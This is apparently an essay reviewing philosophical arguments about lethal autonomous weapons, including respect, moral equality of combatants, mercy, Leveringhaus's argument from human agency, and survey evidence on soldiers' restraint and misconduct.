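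Sparrow considers whether a complex machine might have enough agency to interrupt the officer's intention, which would also produce the responsibility gap that he and others have described. But he accepts that at least some of the weapons then in development would probably have no agency. For those he appeals to convention, since what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on what people take it to mean. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, and societies differ about what counts as mutilation, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead. Sparrow argues that most people already see sending a robot to kill a human being as similarly contemptuous. In the manuscript version of the paper he compares it to treating people like vermin. On this argument, an officer who sends the rifle hunter does have a relationship with its victims, but the relationship is disrespectful.

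The evidence for such a convention is thin. Sparrow cites a 2013 American survey in which, according to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, 39 per cent of respondents strongly opposed such weapons and 16 per cent somewhat opposed them. Respondents were not asked why, and they may have been worried about malfunctions. In a more useful 2021 survey, reported by Human Rights Watch, 61 per cent of respondents were opposed, and about two-thirds of those opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is roughly 40 per cent of all respondents, which is a large minority but not a settled social understanding.

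Even a real convention might give only a weak reason. The same article gives the example of an imaginary society in which touching a stranger with the left hand is an insult. People there have some reason to avoid this, but nobody would hesitate to use both hands to pull a stranger from a burning car. If autonomous weapons saved many lives, respect for the people saved could outweigh the insult to those killed. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect*, similarly think that sending machines is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect when an army may permissibly send soldiers but machines would kill fewer civilians.

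In their later paper with Skerker they add that the weapons usually held to be evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do. Sparrow had already rejected this test in his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), because accepted weapons also cause terrible suffering. He is right that suffering alone does not explain which weapons people condemn, and this supports his claim that shared attitudes partly explain it. But attitudes change. Sparrow allows that if the campaign for a ban fails, the revulsion may fade, as it did for artillery and submarines, and his argument would then no longer hold. He calls the case much weaker than critics might like, though strong enough to justify seeking a treaty.

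### Rights that soldiers give up only to other people

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins try to put the objection on firmer ground. They begin with the *moral equality of combatants*, the usual name for Walzer's view that soldiers on both sides may attack each other. Killing is normally wrong because the victim has a *claim-right* against it, meaning a right that places others under a duty. Their argument explains how soldiers come to lack that protection against each other, and why machines do not benefit:

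1. Enemy soldiers may attack each other without wronging each other because each side has ceded to the other its claim-right not to be attacked.
2. People can cede such a right only to someone who can bear duties, which takes an appreciation of the value of human life.
3. A machine cannot appreciate that value, because it has no life of its own to enjoy or lose.
4. An officer who holds a permission to attack may not pass it to something that cannot hold it.
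5. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs the soldiers it attacks, even if they were liable to attack by human beings.

Skerker and colleagues derive this agreement, which nobody actually signs, from a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. A foreign police officer does not wrong a tourist by giving her a lawful order, because the tourist owes some deference to the institution that protects the people around her. Soldiers likewise leave their enemies free to do their job if those enemies serve a basically just state and follow the rules, and they receive the same freedom in return. The fourth step works like professional confidentiality. A client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not agreed to let him send them to another firm.

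This version avoids the problem of soldiers' actual motives because it requires only that the attacker be *able* to act for moral reasons. The racist soldier has that ability, even though he misuses it, so he may have a permission that the machine lacks. An army of trained dogs, children or remorseless sociopaths would wrong its victims in the same way as the machine, because none of them can bear the relevant duties.

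Anyone who rejects the moral equality of combatants will not accept the first step. Some of Walzer's critics believe that soldiers become liable by contributing to an unjust threat. On that view, an unjust attacker has already lost his protection and does not need to cede it to anyone. Skerker and colleagues do not defend moral equality at length, since their main purpose is to explain why many people find robot killing grotesque. One of the three admits that he does not find being killed by a robot any worse than being killed by a terrorist.

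Even if the doctrine is correct, soldiers might consent to the use of autonomous weapons against them. The accountant may not forward the papers without permission, but the client could give it. Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers accept rules that let both armies pursue their aims while limiting suffering. If autonomous weapons recognised surrender more reliably than frightened nineteen-year-olds do, a soldier might well choose to let enemy officers use them. He would be giving permission to the officers and ceding nothing to the machine, just as a soldier who accepts that the enemy may fire missiles cedes nothing to a missile. The argument therefore needs a reason why soldiers could not agree to such a rule, and the claim that machines cannot hold rights does not provide one.

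### The comparison with shells and missiles

Heller's comparison with older weapons also counts against the arguments from reasons and respect. An artillery shell has no reasons for what it does and no respect for anyone, and the gun crew doesn't know who it will kill, just as the people who launched the rifle hunter don't know who it will kill. Jenkins and Purves make this objection to Sparrow and call the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory".

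An opponent of autonomous weapons can accept the comparison and condemn the older weapons too. Sparrow notes that people often feel uneasy about anonymous long-range killing, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. But most opponents do not want to prohibit artillery, so they need to find a difference between the two.

Skerker and colleagues base their objection on who does the targeting. They argue that a soldier who fires a gun is the one targeting the enemy, however far the bullet travels, whereas an autonomous weapon targets people on its own. The weapon does make the final selection, but it is less clear why that should matter. Suppose a crew shells a wood that holds twenty enemy soldiers, and three of them die. Nobody chose those three, who happened to be standing where the shells landed. If the crew instead sends three autonomous weapons armed with rifles, software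 selects the three who die. It would be strange if they had a complaint that the soldiers killed by the shelling did not.

Nagel's principle may even favour the drones. According to Skerker and colleagues, it mainly requires attackers to respond to something the victim chose to do, such as becoming a combatant. A weapon that attacks only armed personnel comes closer to meeting this requirement than a shell that kills everyone near the point of impact.

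Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to a weapon choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. They accept an awkward consequence, which is that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face a serious moral objection that an ordinary mine does not. They add that the civilian lives it spared would also count, and might outweigh the objection.

Schwarz and Renic reply to Heller that a soldier who fires at an unseen enemy still understands what it means to kill. Skerker and colleagues say much the same of a missile officer on a submarine, and Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues still play a crucial part in ethical decisions in war, pointing to the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. But the commander who launches an autonomous weapon can have the same understanding, so it does not distinguish autonomous weapons from these other weapons either.

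The remaining reply is that an autonomous weapon's own agency comes between the commander and the victim. Skerker and colleagues consider a dilemma for this view. If the machine is simple, it is a tool and the commander does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it may be a moral agent, and soldiers could cede their rights to it. They accept the point about simple machines. Both hypothetical weapons in this debate match signals or images to a profile and are probably simple in this sense, so the argument from moral equality does not obviously rule out even the rifle hunter.

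Skerker and colleagues deny that good conduct would prove a sophisticated machine to be a moral agent. Soldiers break the rules of war by misjudging the facts or reacting too slowly, as well as by weighing the moral considerations wrongly. A machine that rarely made mistakes of fact or execution could therefore follow the rules better than soldiers do without understanding why the rules matter. This is a convincing reason to think the machine would not be a moral agent, but it does not show that the machine would be more than a tool. Giving a missile sharper sensors and faster reactions does not mean that the commander has handed the killing over to it. To distinguish autonomous weapons from missiles, Skerker and colleagues need a machine independent enough that its choices are no longer the commander's, yet unable to bear duties of its own. Such a machine may be possible, but they give no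 test for recognising one.

Given this comparison, these arguments fail as objections to weapons like the radar hunter, and probably to the rifle hunter. The comparison does not refute Sparrow's appeal to convention, because a society can attach a meaning to being killed by a robot that it does not attach to being killed by a shell, but the strength of his argument then depends on the strength of that convention.

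### Dignity and the right to mercy

Campaigners usually express these concerns in terms of human dignity, the worth every person has simply by being human. Zając quotes Heyns, who wrote in 2016 that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to "an object that has to be destroyed", and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who argued in 2018 that whoever takes a life must first truly understand its value and the significance of its loss.

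Zając answers Heyns that soldiers in battle attack each other as *threats*. They cannot attend to the other qualities of an enemy who is shooting at them until he is dead, disabled or willing to surrender. A machine that obeys the law of war would stop attacking at the same point. It could even take more risks to capture him, because nobody would die if the enemy destroyed it. Zając replies to Docherty that few soldiers in history can have met her standard, even among those who fought well for a just cause, and that nobody could check whether they did. In his view, people have a right to be *treated* in certain ways by their enemies but no right to be thought of in certain ways.

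He then equates the treatment that dignity requires with what international humanitarian law already demands. That step needs more argument, because the ban on mutilating the dead shows that law can prohibit conduct mainly for the contempt it expresses. A treaty against autonomous weapons could add another rule of that kind, and existing law cannot settle whether states should add one. Zając's demand for a specific wrong to a specific person is still useful, since "dignity" can otherwise become a label for any strong moral disapproval. Some opponents of the weapons share his doubts. He cites Amanda Sharkey, who supports a ban but does not consider dignity the most compelling reason for one.

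Zając thinks that only one dignity argument is both valid and distinct from worries about law or consequences, namely that machines cannot show *mercy*, which means deciding to spare an enemy whom one would be justified in killing. In his example from the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant saw enemy troops escaping across a bridge during the Confederate evacuation of Richmond and did not bring up his artillery. Grant said that he had not had the heart to fire on defeated, fleeing men, and that he hoped to capture them soon. Over the following week those troops fought his men in some of the most desperate combat of the war, and Grant worried that they would get away and become guerrillas.

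Grant's mercy put his own soldiers at risk, but Zając argues that it carried about as little risk as mercy in war can. Grant knew the strategic situation and had the authority to expose his men to danger. A private who spares an enemy rifleman has neither that knowledge nor that authority, and the rifleman may kill one of the private's comrades the next day. Zając expects such acts to do more harm than good on average if the private's side is fighting justly, and he thinks the private should not be fighting at all if it isn't. He makes an exception for children and for people forced to fight by threats of death, who are innocent even while they are dangerous. He suggests that commanders could partly protect them by capturing them instead of killing them, or by giving autonomous weapons stricter rules.

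He concludes from this that combatants who keep fighting have no right to mercy, and that a lack of mercy is too weak a reason to ban a whole category of weapons. The estimate of harm is a guess, since he gives no figures on how often a spared enemy goes on to kill. He may well be right about the rifleman's rights. But it is often good to give what nobody could have demanded, and Grant's restraint may have been admirable even though no one on that bridge had a right to it.

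## Leveringhaus's argument from human agency

Grant could permissibly have fired on the men crossing the bridge, but he let them go. Leveringhaus (2016) bases an objection to autonomous weapons on this human ability to refrain from a permissible killing in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, an article published online in March 2016 and in print in 2018. He calls the objection the *argument from human agency* and also defends it in a short book, *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). According to a review by Phelps, a Royal Air Force lawyer, Leveringhaus asks in the book whether something valuable is lost when a machine, even a faultless one, replaces a person who can feel empathy or show mercy.

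### The steps of the argument

1. People decide what an autonomous weapon will attack when they program and launch it. The weapon executes that decision.
2. A soldier with orders to execute the same decision can still decline to shoot, even at a lawful target.
3. The weapon cannot decline. Once it has selected a target, it attacks.
4. Killing a person is so grave that someone should be able to reconsider it until the last moment.
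5. Replacing the soldier with the weapon therefore removes something valuable, and anyone who does so needs a good justification.

Leveringhaus opposes lethal autonomous weapons, but his argument begins by accepting, like Heller, that people make the decision to kill. In 2013 and again in 2022, he rejected the claim that the machines choose who dies. His 2013 comparison of robots with soldiers under orders left out the soldier's ability to disobey, the difference on which the argument from human agency depends.

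In his 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus compares the micro-choice to a mortar shell that happens to kill one enemy soldier and miss the next. The shell's victim and the machine's were both in the wrong place at the wrong time, and he sees no moral difference between their deaths in that respect. He objects to the fact that nobody can call off the killing after launch, rather than to the micro-choice itself, so his argument is directed at weapons that work without an operator on stand-by.

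A machine cannot decline to attack in the way a soldier can. The radar hunter does break off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but in doing so it follows a rule that its makers wrote. The rifle hunter may unpredictably dive at the man on the left instead of the man on the right, but nothing in its software could lead it to spare a man because he was weeping. A soldier can respond to a fact that nobody had in mind when they gave the order. The argument requires only this kind of "ability to do otherwise", so it does not depend on whether human beings have free will in some deeper sense.

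Leveringhaus explains the fourth step in a post for the ICRC's blog, *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict* (2017). He thinks there should be an opportunity to reconsider a decision to kill, even if the law allows the killing, because human life is valuable and the decision to take it is among the gravest anyone can make.

This reasoning applies to weapons that target radars as well as those that target people carrying rifles, since an officer can feel pity for a radar's crew. It does not apply to a naval gun that shoots down missiles, because a missile has nobody aboard to spare.

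### Pity for people who may be killed

One objection is that enemy combatants are liable to attack, so a weapon that never spares them does no moral harm. Leveringhaus answers that "rights do not always tell the whole moral story". He thinks killing is rarely desirable, even when it is permissible. This is especially true in war, where a person's status as a combatant is enough to make him a target. An attack may kill an army cook in his bunk on the first morning of a war, before he has harmed anyone. Killing him wrongs nobody on Walzer's view, but it would still have been better to let him live.

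The best-known illustration comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Walzer quotes it in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky 2025) uses it to develop its own version of the argument. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also did not feel like shooting. He had come to Spain to shoot at "Fascists", and this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Walzer comments that killing such a soldier is not against the rules of war. If the man had had a rifle slung over his back, the rifle hunter would have dived at him even though he was holding up his trousers.

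Leveringhaus believes the issue of agency points to a wider problem in just-war theory about the role of moral rights. Much of the theory is about who has lost the right not to be attacked, and why. A theorist who considered nothing else would have to say that Orwell did no better by lowering his rifle than he would have by shooting the man in the back, because neither act wrongs anyone. If Orwell did do better, just-war theorists also have to assess acts that are good but that nobody could have demanded.

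Walzer's critics would describe some of these cases differently. If soldiers who fight for a just cause are not liable to be killed, an attacker on the unjust side has a duty not to shoot them, and he respects their rights by refusing. The power to refuse would then matter more than Leveringhaus claims, but mainly for soldiers on the unjust side.

Cantrell (2019), in his master's thesis *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, takes the argument to be about the dignity of the person killed. He replies, quoting the military analyst Paul Scharre, that no tradition gives combatants a right to a dignified death and that there is nothing dignified about drowning in a sinking ship. This reading is understandable, because Leveringhaus's article describes the freedom not to pull the trigger as essential for "retaining our humanity". But Leveringhaus wrote in 2022 that his argument does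 not depend on an account of dignity, so Cantrell's reply does not address it. If anything, the horrors of an ordinary death in battle are a reason to want soldiers who sometimes spare people.

It is less clear who loses something when a weapon replaces a soldier. It may be the enemy, who loses a chance of being spared, and that loss can be counted in lives. The phrase about "our humanity" suggests that the loss falls on the people who wage the war, and they would suffer it even if the soldier would have fired anyway. Zając classifies the argument as one about consequences in a broad sense, and he adds a consequence that has little to do with pity. An autonomous weapon would never refuse an order because it believed the war was unjust. Governments planning an unjust war now need many people to go along with it, and with autonomous weapons they would need fewer.

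The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky restate the argument in legal terms. International humanitarian law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. Soldiers use less force than the law allows, whereas autonomous weapons would systematically use all of it. An army could therefore obey the rules better than before and still fight a harsher war. How much harsher would depend on how often soldiers hold their fire, which is disputed.

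Unlike Leveringhaus in 2022, the two lawyers tie the freedom to refrain to human dignity. They also value the choice itself, whatever the motive. A soldier may decide not to shoot out of compassion or on an inexplicable impulse, and they think this possibility keeps war from becoming a closed system with fixed outcomes. Their argument does not depend on soldiers being kind more often than cruel. But it is hard to see what is valuable about an unexplained impulse. A soldier who holds his fire because he resents his sergeant has the same freedom as Orwell, and so does a soldier who shoots a prisoner. The freedom seems valuable because people sometimes use it for good reasons, and anyone who defends it on that ground has to count the bad uses too.

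Heller argues that soldiers do not need compassion to comply with the law, that its benefits in combat are far smaller than the harm done by stress and anger, and that it can itself lead to bad results. Leveringhaus never claimed that the law requires mercy, so the first point does not affect his argument, but the second bears on how much the power to refrain is worth overall. Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), deny that critics of the weapons must think soldiers are mostly good, and Leveringhaus's argument does not require that belief either. But if soldiers almost never spared anyone, the enemy would lose very little when machines replaced those soldiers.

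### What a bomber pilot can still refuse

Long before autonomous weapons appeared, air warfare made it hard for pilots to pity the people they bombed. In NATO's war over Kosovo, pilots flying at 15,000 feet received target coordinates, released their bombs and returned to base without seeing the people below. The writer Michael Ignatieff called this a "virtual war". Leveringhaus treats it as a serious challenge to his argument, because if pilots can hardly reconsider a killing, autonomous weapons remove little human agency.

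He replies that the pilot still has to decide whether to push the button and that an operator on the loop can still override the weapon. An out-of-the-loop weapon removes human agency entirely once someone has deployed it. He concedes that an operator's real chance to override an attack might be "vanishingly small", and that if it is, autonomous weapons are less unusual than they seem and many established weapons are more troubling than people commonly assume.

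However, someone also pushes a button to launch the rifle hunter. Its commander can refuse to send it, and her refusal would be as much an exercise of human agency as the pilot's. But she cannot respond to anything about the man the drone will find, because when she launches it she does not know that he will be holding up his trousers. To spare someone as Orwell did, a person must be able to stop the attack and know something about who is about to die. The pilot over Kosovo could stop the attack until he released the bomb, but he knew almost nothing about his victims. The drone's commander knows no more than he did, and she may lose the power to stop the attack hours before the drone strikes.

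Autonomy is only one possible cause of such a delay. A cruise missile that flies 1,000 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour takes 75 minutes to arrive. If its crew cannot recall it, they lose the chance to reconsider for far longer than the commander of a rifle hunter that finds its target in two minutes. In his 2017 post for the ICRC, Leveringhaus distinguishes *causal distance*, which grows with the number of steps between a person's act and the death, from *temporal distance*, the time between them, as when a landmine kills someone twenty years after a soldier buried it. He says that both make it hard to change one's mind about killing. By that standard, the landmine is worse than the cruise missile, and an autonomous drone with a reliable recall link is better than either.

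The argument therefore counts against any weapon that kills long after a person could last have stopped it. Leveringhaus seems willing to accept this. It is more of a problem for campaigners who want to prohibit autonomous weapons but not cruise missiles.

Autonomous weapons differ from most missiles in how many people they can replace. If sixty soldiers clear a valley, each of them can refuse to shoot at any point in the operation. If one commander launches sixty drones instead, her refusal would spare everyone in the valley, but once she agrees, the attack needs no one else's agreement. She knows more about what she is agreeing to if she limits the attack to a small area and a short time, although whether such limits preserve enough of her agency depends on the weapon.

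### Lives saved and agency lost

People sometimes hold back when they should not. In the 2017 post, Leveringhaus gives the example of a hostage taker threatening a small child. He writes that it would be wrong not to shoot him, but that the opportunity to reconsider should still be preserved. Suppose that police marksmen hesitate in one such case in ten, and the child dies, while a machine never hesitates or misses. In a hundred cases, ten children would die because the opportunity was preserved. Few people would accept that to preserve a choice that should be made the same way every time.

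By 2022 Leveringhaus accepted that other considerations could outweigh the value of being able to spare an enemy combatant, especially if autonomous weapons greatly reduced casualties, because sparing a combatant is not a duty. He notes that this makes his argument weaker than objections based on dignity, whose supporters usually hold that saving lives, however many, cannot justify a killing that violates a person's dignity. Leveringhaus requires only that the humanitarian gain be high, and he puts the burden of proof on the weapons' defenders.

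A hypothetical case can illustrate the size of this burden. An army has to take a valley from enemy soldiers who are all liable to be attacked. Its planners have reliable estimates of how many people will die, including any killed later by enemy soldiers the army spares.

| Way of fighting | Own soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Enemy soldiers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 12 | 9 | 40 | 61 |
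| Drones without an operator | 0 | 4 | 45 | 49 |
| The same drones with an operator who can cancel attacks | 0 | 5 | 43 | 48 |

The infantry would spare five enemy soldiers whom the unsupervised drones would kill. The operator would spare two of those five, and one of the two would later kill a civilian.

Compared with the infantry, the unsupervised drones save twelve soldiers and five civilians but kill five people who would otherwise have lived, a net gain of twelve lives. Someone who sees no value in the power to refrain will say that a gain of one life would have been enough, while someone who believes that autonomous killing violates dignity may say that no gain would be. Leveringhaus's position is between these two, but he doesn't say how many lives must be saved to make up for the loss of human agency. Two people could accept his argument, one requiring a gain of five lives and the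 other fifty, and nothing in it would show which of them was wrong.

It is also unclear whether the required gain should grow with the number of people killed. The unsupervised drones kill 45 enemy soldiers, so the army saves roughly one life for every four killings it delegates to them. That ratio matters if each killing without a chance of mercy is a separate loss, but only the total gain matters if the loss lies in having such a force at all.

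The burden of proof is still useful because it requires the weapons' defenders to state what they are comparing. The twelve soldiers survive because they stay out of the valley, which they could also do if an operator were watching the drones. A defender who has to justify removing the operator therefore cannot count their survival as a benefit. Compared with the supervised drones, the unsupervised ones save one civilian but kill two more enemy soldiers, so one more person dies overall. Someone who gives civilians priority over combatants might still choose the unsupervised drones, but the case for them is far weaker than it seemed when they were compared with infantry. It would become stronger if the enemy could jam the operator's link, or if the operator approved everything without looking.

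### Weapons programmed to spare people

Engineers could try to meet the objection that machines cannot hold back by building one that does. Cantrell suggests a weapon based on Arkin's ethical governor that would first try to evade or subdue an enemy by non-lethal means. It would kill only when its rules required it to, for example when a member of its squad was in imminent danger of capture. It could be instructed to spare any enemy soldier who posed no direct threat to it or to soldiers nearby, though Cantrell admits that this would not be simple to program. If this worked, the weapon would probably have spared Orwell's half-dressed man, even where a rifleman in a worse temper than Orwell might have shot him.

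Leveringhaus could answer that any mercy here comes from the programmers, who extended it in advance to a category of people. Their rule covers only the reasons they foresaw. Suppose an armed soldier stops in the road to pick up an injured dog. A rifleman might lower his gun, while the drone would classify the soldier as an armed threat a few metres from its squad. The programmers could add an exception for dogs, but the next case would involve something else, just as no list of gestures covers every way of surrendering. This answer is less convincing against a learned system, which can respond to features that nobody listed. Every machine carries out its programming, but that does not prevent engineers from building one that weighs reasons for mercy.

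A cruder design shows what is valuable about the power to refrain. Suppose soldiers hold their fire in one encounter out of ten, and engineers build a drone that aborts one attack in ten at random. The drone would spare as many people as the soldiers do, and its attacks would be no more predetermined than theirs. But few people would call this mercy, because the drone doesn't abort for any reason related to the person it spares.

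A machine can spare lives, and Cantrell's design might spare more people than soldiers do. But it may be unable to see a reason to let a particular man live and act on that reason. Better programming could answer the argument from human agency if the argument depends only on lives being spared. If it depends instead on a person feeling pity, it is close to the arguments about right reasons and respect, and is open to the same awkward comparison with shells and missiles.

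Human refusal does have one advantage over programmed mercy. A government that found its drones too lenient could change the rule in all of them overnight, but no amount of training or punishment can remove its soldiers' ability to disobey. This supports Zając's concern about unjust wars more than it supports the concern about pity, because here refusal is a check on the people who give the orders. He treats this as a valid worry about peace and authoritarian rule. But because it concerns consequences, it too has to be weighed against the lives the weapons might save.

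### From resistance to recklessness

Leveringhaus claimed less for his argument over time. In the abstract of the 2016 article, he says the replacement of human agency "should be resisted". In the 2017 post, he says the need for a chance to reconsider is a strong moral argument against developing and deploying weapons with automated kill chains. By 2022, he thought the argument was "not sufficient" to show that replacing human agency is categorically impermissible, and that it "merely tries to raise the justificatory bar". This brought him back towards his 2013 position, when he considered a blanket ban unjustified at first sight and asked whether the weapons were safe to operate or inherently uncontrollable.

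Leveringhaus's main objection in the 2022 chapter is that using such weapons is usually reckless. He expects armed forces to program them mostly to attack things that a machine can recognise, such as tanks, submarines and radar stations, so the greatest danger is to people who get in the way. An autonomous tank might run over a civilian while speeding towards its target, or a submarine might misidentify a boat full of refugees as an enemy vessel. A robot that learns from experience might classify children as threats after one child throws a rock at it. A commander who launches such a weapon knows that something of this kind may happen, even without intending it or being able to foresee the particular accident. Leveringhaus allows for exceptions, such as use in extremely remote areas.

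Leveringhaus compares autonomous weapons with precision weapons. One hypothesis is that armed forces take greater risks with precision weapons because they trust them, for instance by using them over crowded cities, where accidents are bound to happen. Autonomous weapons could encourage the same overconfidence, and their behaviour is also hard to predict.

To the objection that human soldiers are unpredictable too, Leveringhaus replies that machines will not take over all of their tasks, especially those that require telling combatants from civilians, so the scope for human error will remain. He also thought that the machines of the time were unlikely to perform better than people. That judgement is four years old, and it has to be made again for each weapon and task. Finally, he argues that a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than a single soldier. This is true of an autonomous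 tank but hardly of the rifle hunter, which carries one small charge.

The charge of recklessness weakens as weapons become more predictable, unlike the argument from human agency, but both call for much the same remedy. Leveringhaus concludes that deploying an unpredictable weapon seems reckless unless humans continue to oversee it and an operator can quickly regain control. He asks how anyone would regain control of an autonomous submarine in an undisclosed part of the high seas. An operator who could stop the submarine from sinking a boat full of refugees could also, out of pity for the crew, stop it from attacking an enemy warship.

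## Human restraint, human cruelty and the claim that machines would kill fewer people

A soldier's freedom to disobey can save an enemy's life, but soldiers also use it to loot, beat and murder. The evidence on how often they do either is patchy, and the best-known figure is probably wrong.

### Soldiers who did not shoot

S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian in the Second World War, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only 15 to 20 per cent of combat infantrymen ever fired their weapons in battle. He believed that a normal, healthy man has an inner resistance to killing and usually does not know it. If Marshall was right, a hundred machines that always attacked would supply as many shooters as at least five hundred infantrymen.

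Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, gives several reasons to distrust the figure. Marshall said he had interviewed more than 600 rifle companies after combat. The historian Roger Spiller pointed out that, at the pace Marshall described, the interviews would have continued well after the war. After going through Marshall's papers, Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention" (quoted by History News Network). Marshall also wrote in his memoirs that he had watched nervous American troops on Makin Island in 1943 shoot at anything that moved. He left this out of his reports because he already believed that too little firing was the real problem.

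Records from other armies do not fit his claim either. From the Normandy landings to the German surrender, British and Canadian technical staff questioned officers and men from more than a hundred rifle companies about their weapons. Engen found no sign that the staff noticed widespread non-participation. Canadian officers who commented on the volume of rifle fire in their questionnaires typically complained that there was too much.

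Even an accurate ratio would be weak evidence of mercy. A rifleman may hold his fire because he is terrified, cannot see a target, or has orders to wait until the enemy is close. Marshall's interviews covered one action per company, so he could not know whether the same men held back every time. He also considered the low ratio a fault in training. Dave Grossman, a retired officer who built on his work, claims that the right conditioning can raise the share of soldiers who shoot to almost 100 per cent. If that is true, training could remove most of this restraint even in an army without autonomous weapons.

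Michael Walzer's cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* are better evidence of motive. Besides Orwell's half-dressed man, he recounts two incidents from the First World War. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu found that he could not shoot a man alone like that, and the corporal beside him refused too. Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath behind the lines. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

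Graves's scruple saved nobody, because an enemy survives this way only if everyone who could shoot him chooses not to, as both Italians did. Orwell, Lussu and Graves were writers, and they probably described these moments because they were unusual. Their memoirs show that soldiers sometimes refrain for the reasons Leveringhaus has in mind, but nobody can calculate from them how often this happens.

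### What American troops in Iraq reported

Researchers have somewhat better figures on misconduct. Between August and October 2006, a US Army mental health team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, asking about battlefield ethics for the first time. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reported that only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Human Rights First noted that 17 per cent of each group thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41 per cent of the soldiers and 44 per cent of the Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

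*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports the soldiers' answers to two surveys, a year apart, about their own conduct.

| Soldiers' answers | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Had insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 37% | 34% |
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
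| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, said at the press briefing that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. Wood reports from the same briefing that 10 per cent of the troops admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging property needlessly, so Pollock may have been referring only to torture.

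Supporters of autonomous weapons often cite this survey, but it supports their case only indirectly. The soldiers admitted to kicking people and breaking things, mostly during work that no flying munition would take over. The rifle hunter would replace a soldier's shot, but none of these questions covered whether soldiers had unlawfully shot anyone. The last row of the table may matter most, because if fewer than half of soldiers would report a comrade for killing an innocent person, official records probably miss many such killings and make human troops look better than they are.

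The same research gives some reason to hope that training can improve soldiers' conduct. In late 2007 an American general in Iraq had his officers hold discussions of 60 to 90 minutes with their own troops about scenes from war films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade who answered the survey before this training with 421 who answered it about three months afterwards. The share who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The share who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 42 to 64 per cent. The share who admitted hitting or kicking anyone fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance.

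The study had no control group, and some soldiers may have just learned which answers their officers wanted. But the second group had more combat experience of several kinds, and exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so one would have expected its answers to be worse. Soldiers' conduct apparently depends a good deal on their leaders, which complicates any claim that machines will behave better than humans in general.

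### The case for weapons without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, made the best-known humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons. He argues that soldiers commit crimes and make fatal mistakes because they are afraid, angry, tired or grieving for a friend, whereas engineers can build robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment" (quoted in Renic and Schwarz, *Crimes of Dispassion*). A robot also has no life to protect, so it can take risks to avoid harming civilians. The robot does not have to be perfect for Arkin's argument to hold. If it follows the law of war more reliably than soldiers do, sending soldiers instead will lead to more innocent deaths.

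A checkpoint illustrates the point about risk. Suppose soldiers first see a car when it is 150 metres away and approaching at 15 metres per second. If a bomb in the car could kill them from 50 metres, they have 100 ÷ 15, or about 6.7, seconds to decide whether the driver is an attacker or has missed the signs. A robot could let the car reach the barrier, which would give it another 3.3 seconds to see whether the driver brakes, because the army would lose a machine rather than soldiers if the car exploded.

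This benefit depends on the robot's owner, since a commander who is short of robots may program them to fire at 50 metres too. The benefit also does not require autonomy, because a remote-controlled robot could wait just as long. To justify removing the operator, Arkin's supporters need evidence that operators who are in no danger still make more mistakes than the software would.

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with humanitarian law if properly designed, tested and used. Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz also quote, think the weapons could spare soldiers *moral injury*, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's conscience. Even Heyns accepted in his 2013 report that robots would not act out of revenge or panic, and would not torture anyone unless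 somebody programmed them to. Unlike a soldier, however, a robot programmed to torture could not refuse.

### What a fair comparison would have to measure

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller offers a standard for testing the humanitarian argument. An army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with humanitarian law there at least as well as human soldiers can, and the state that wants to use it must show that it can. He thinks machines may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities they may take decades to meet it or never do so.

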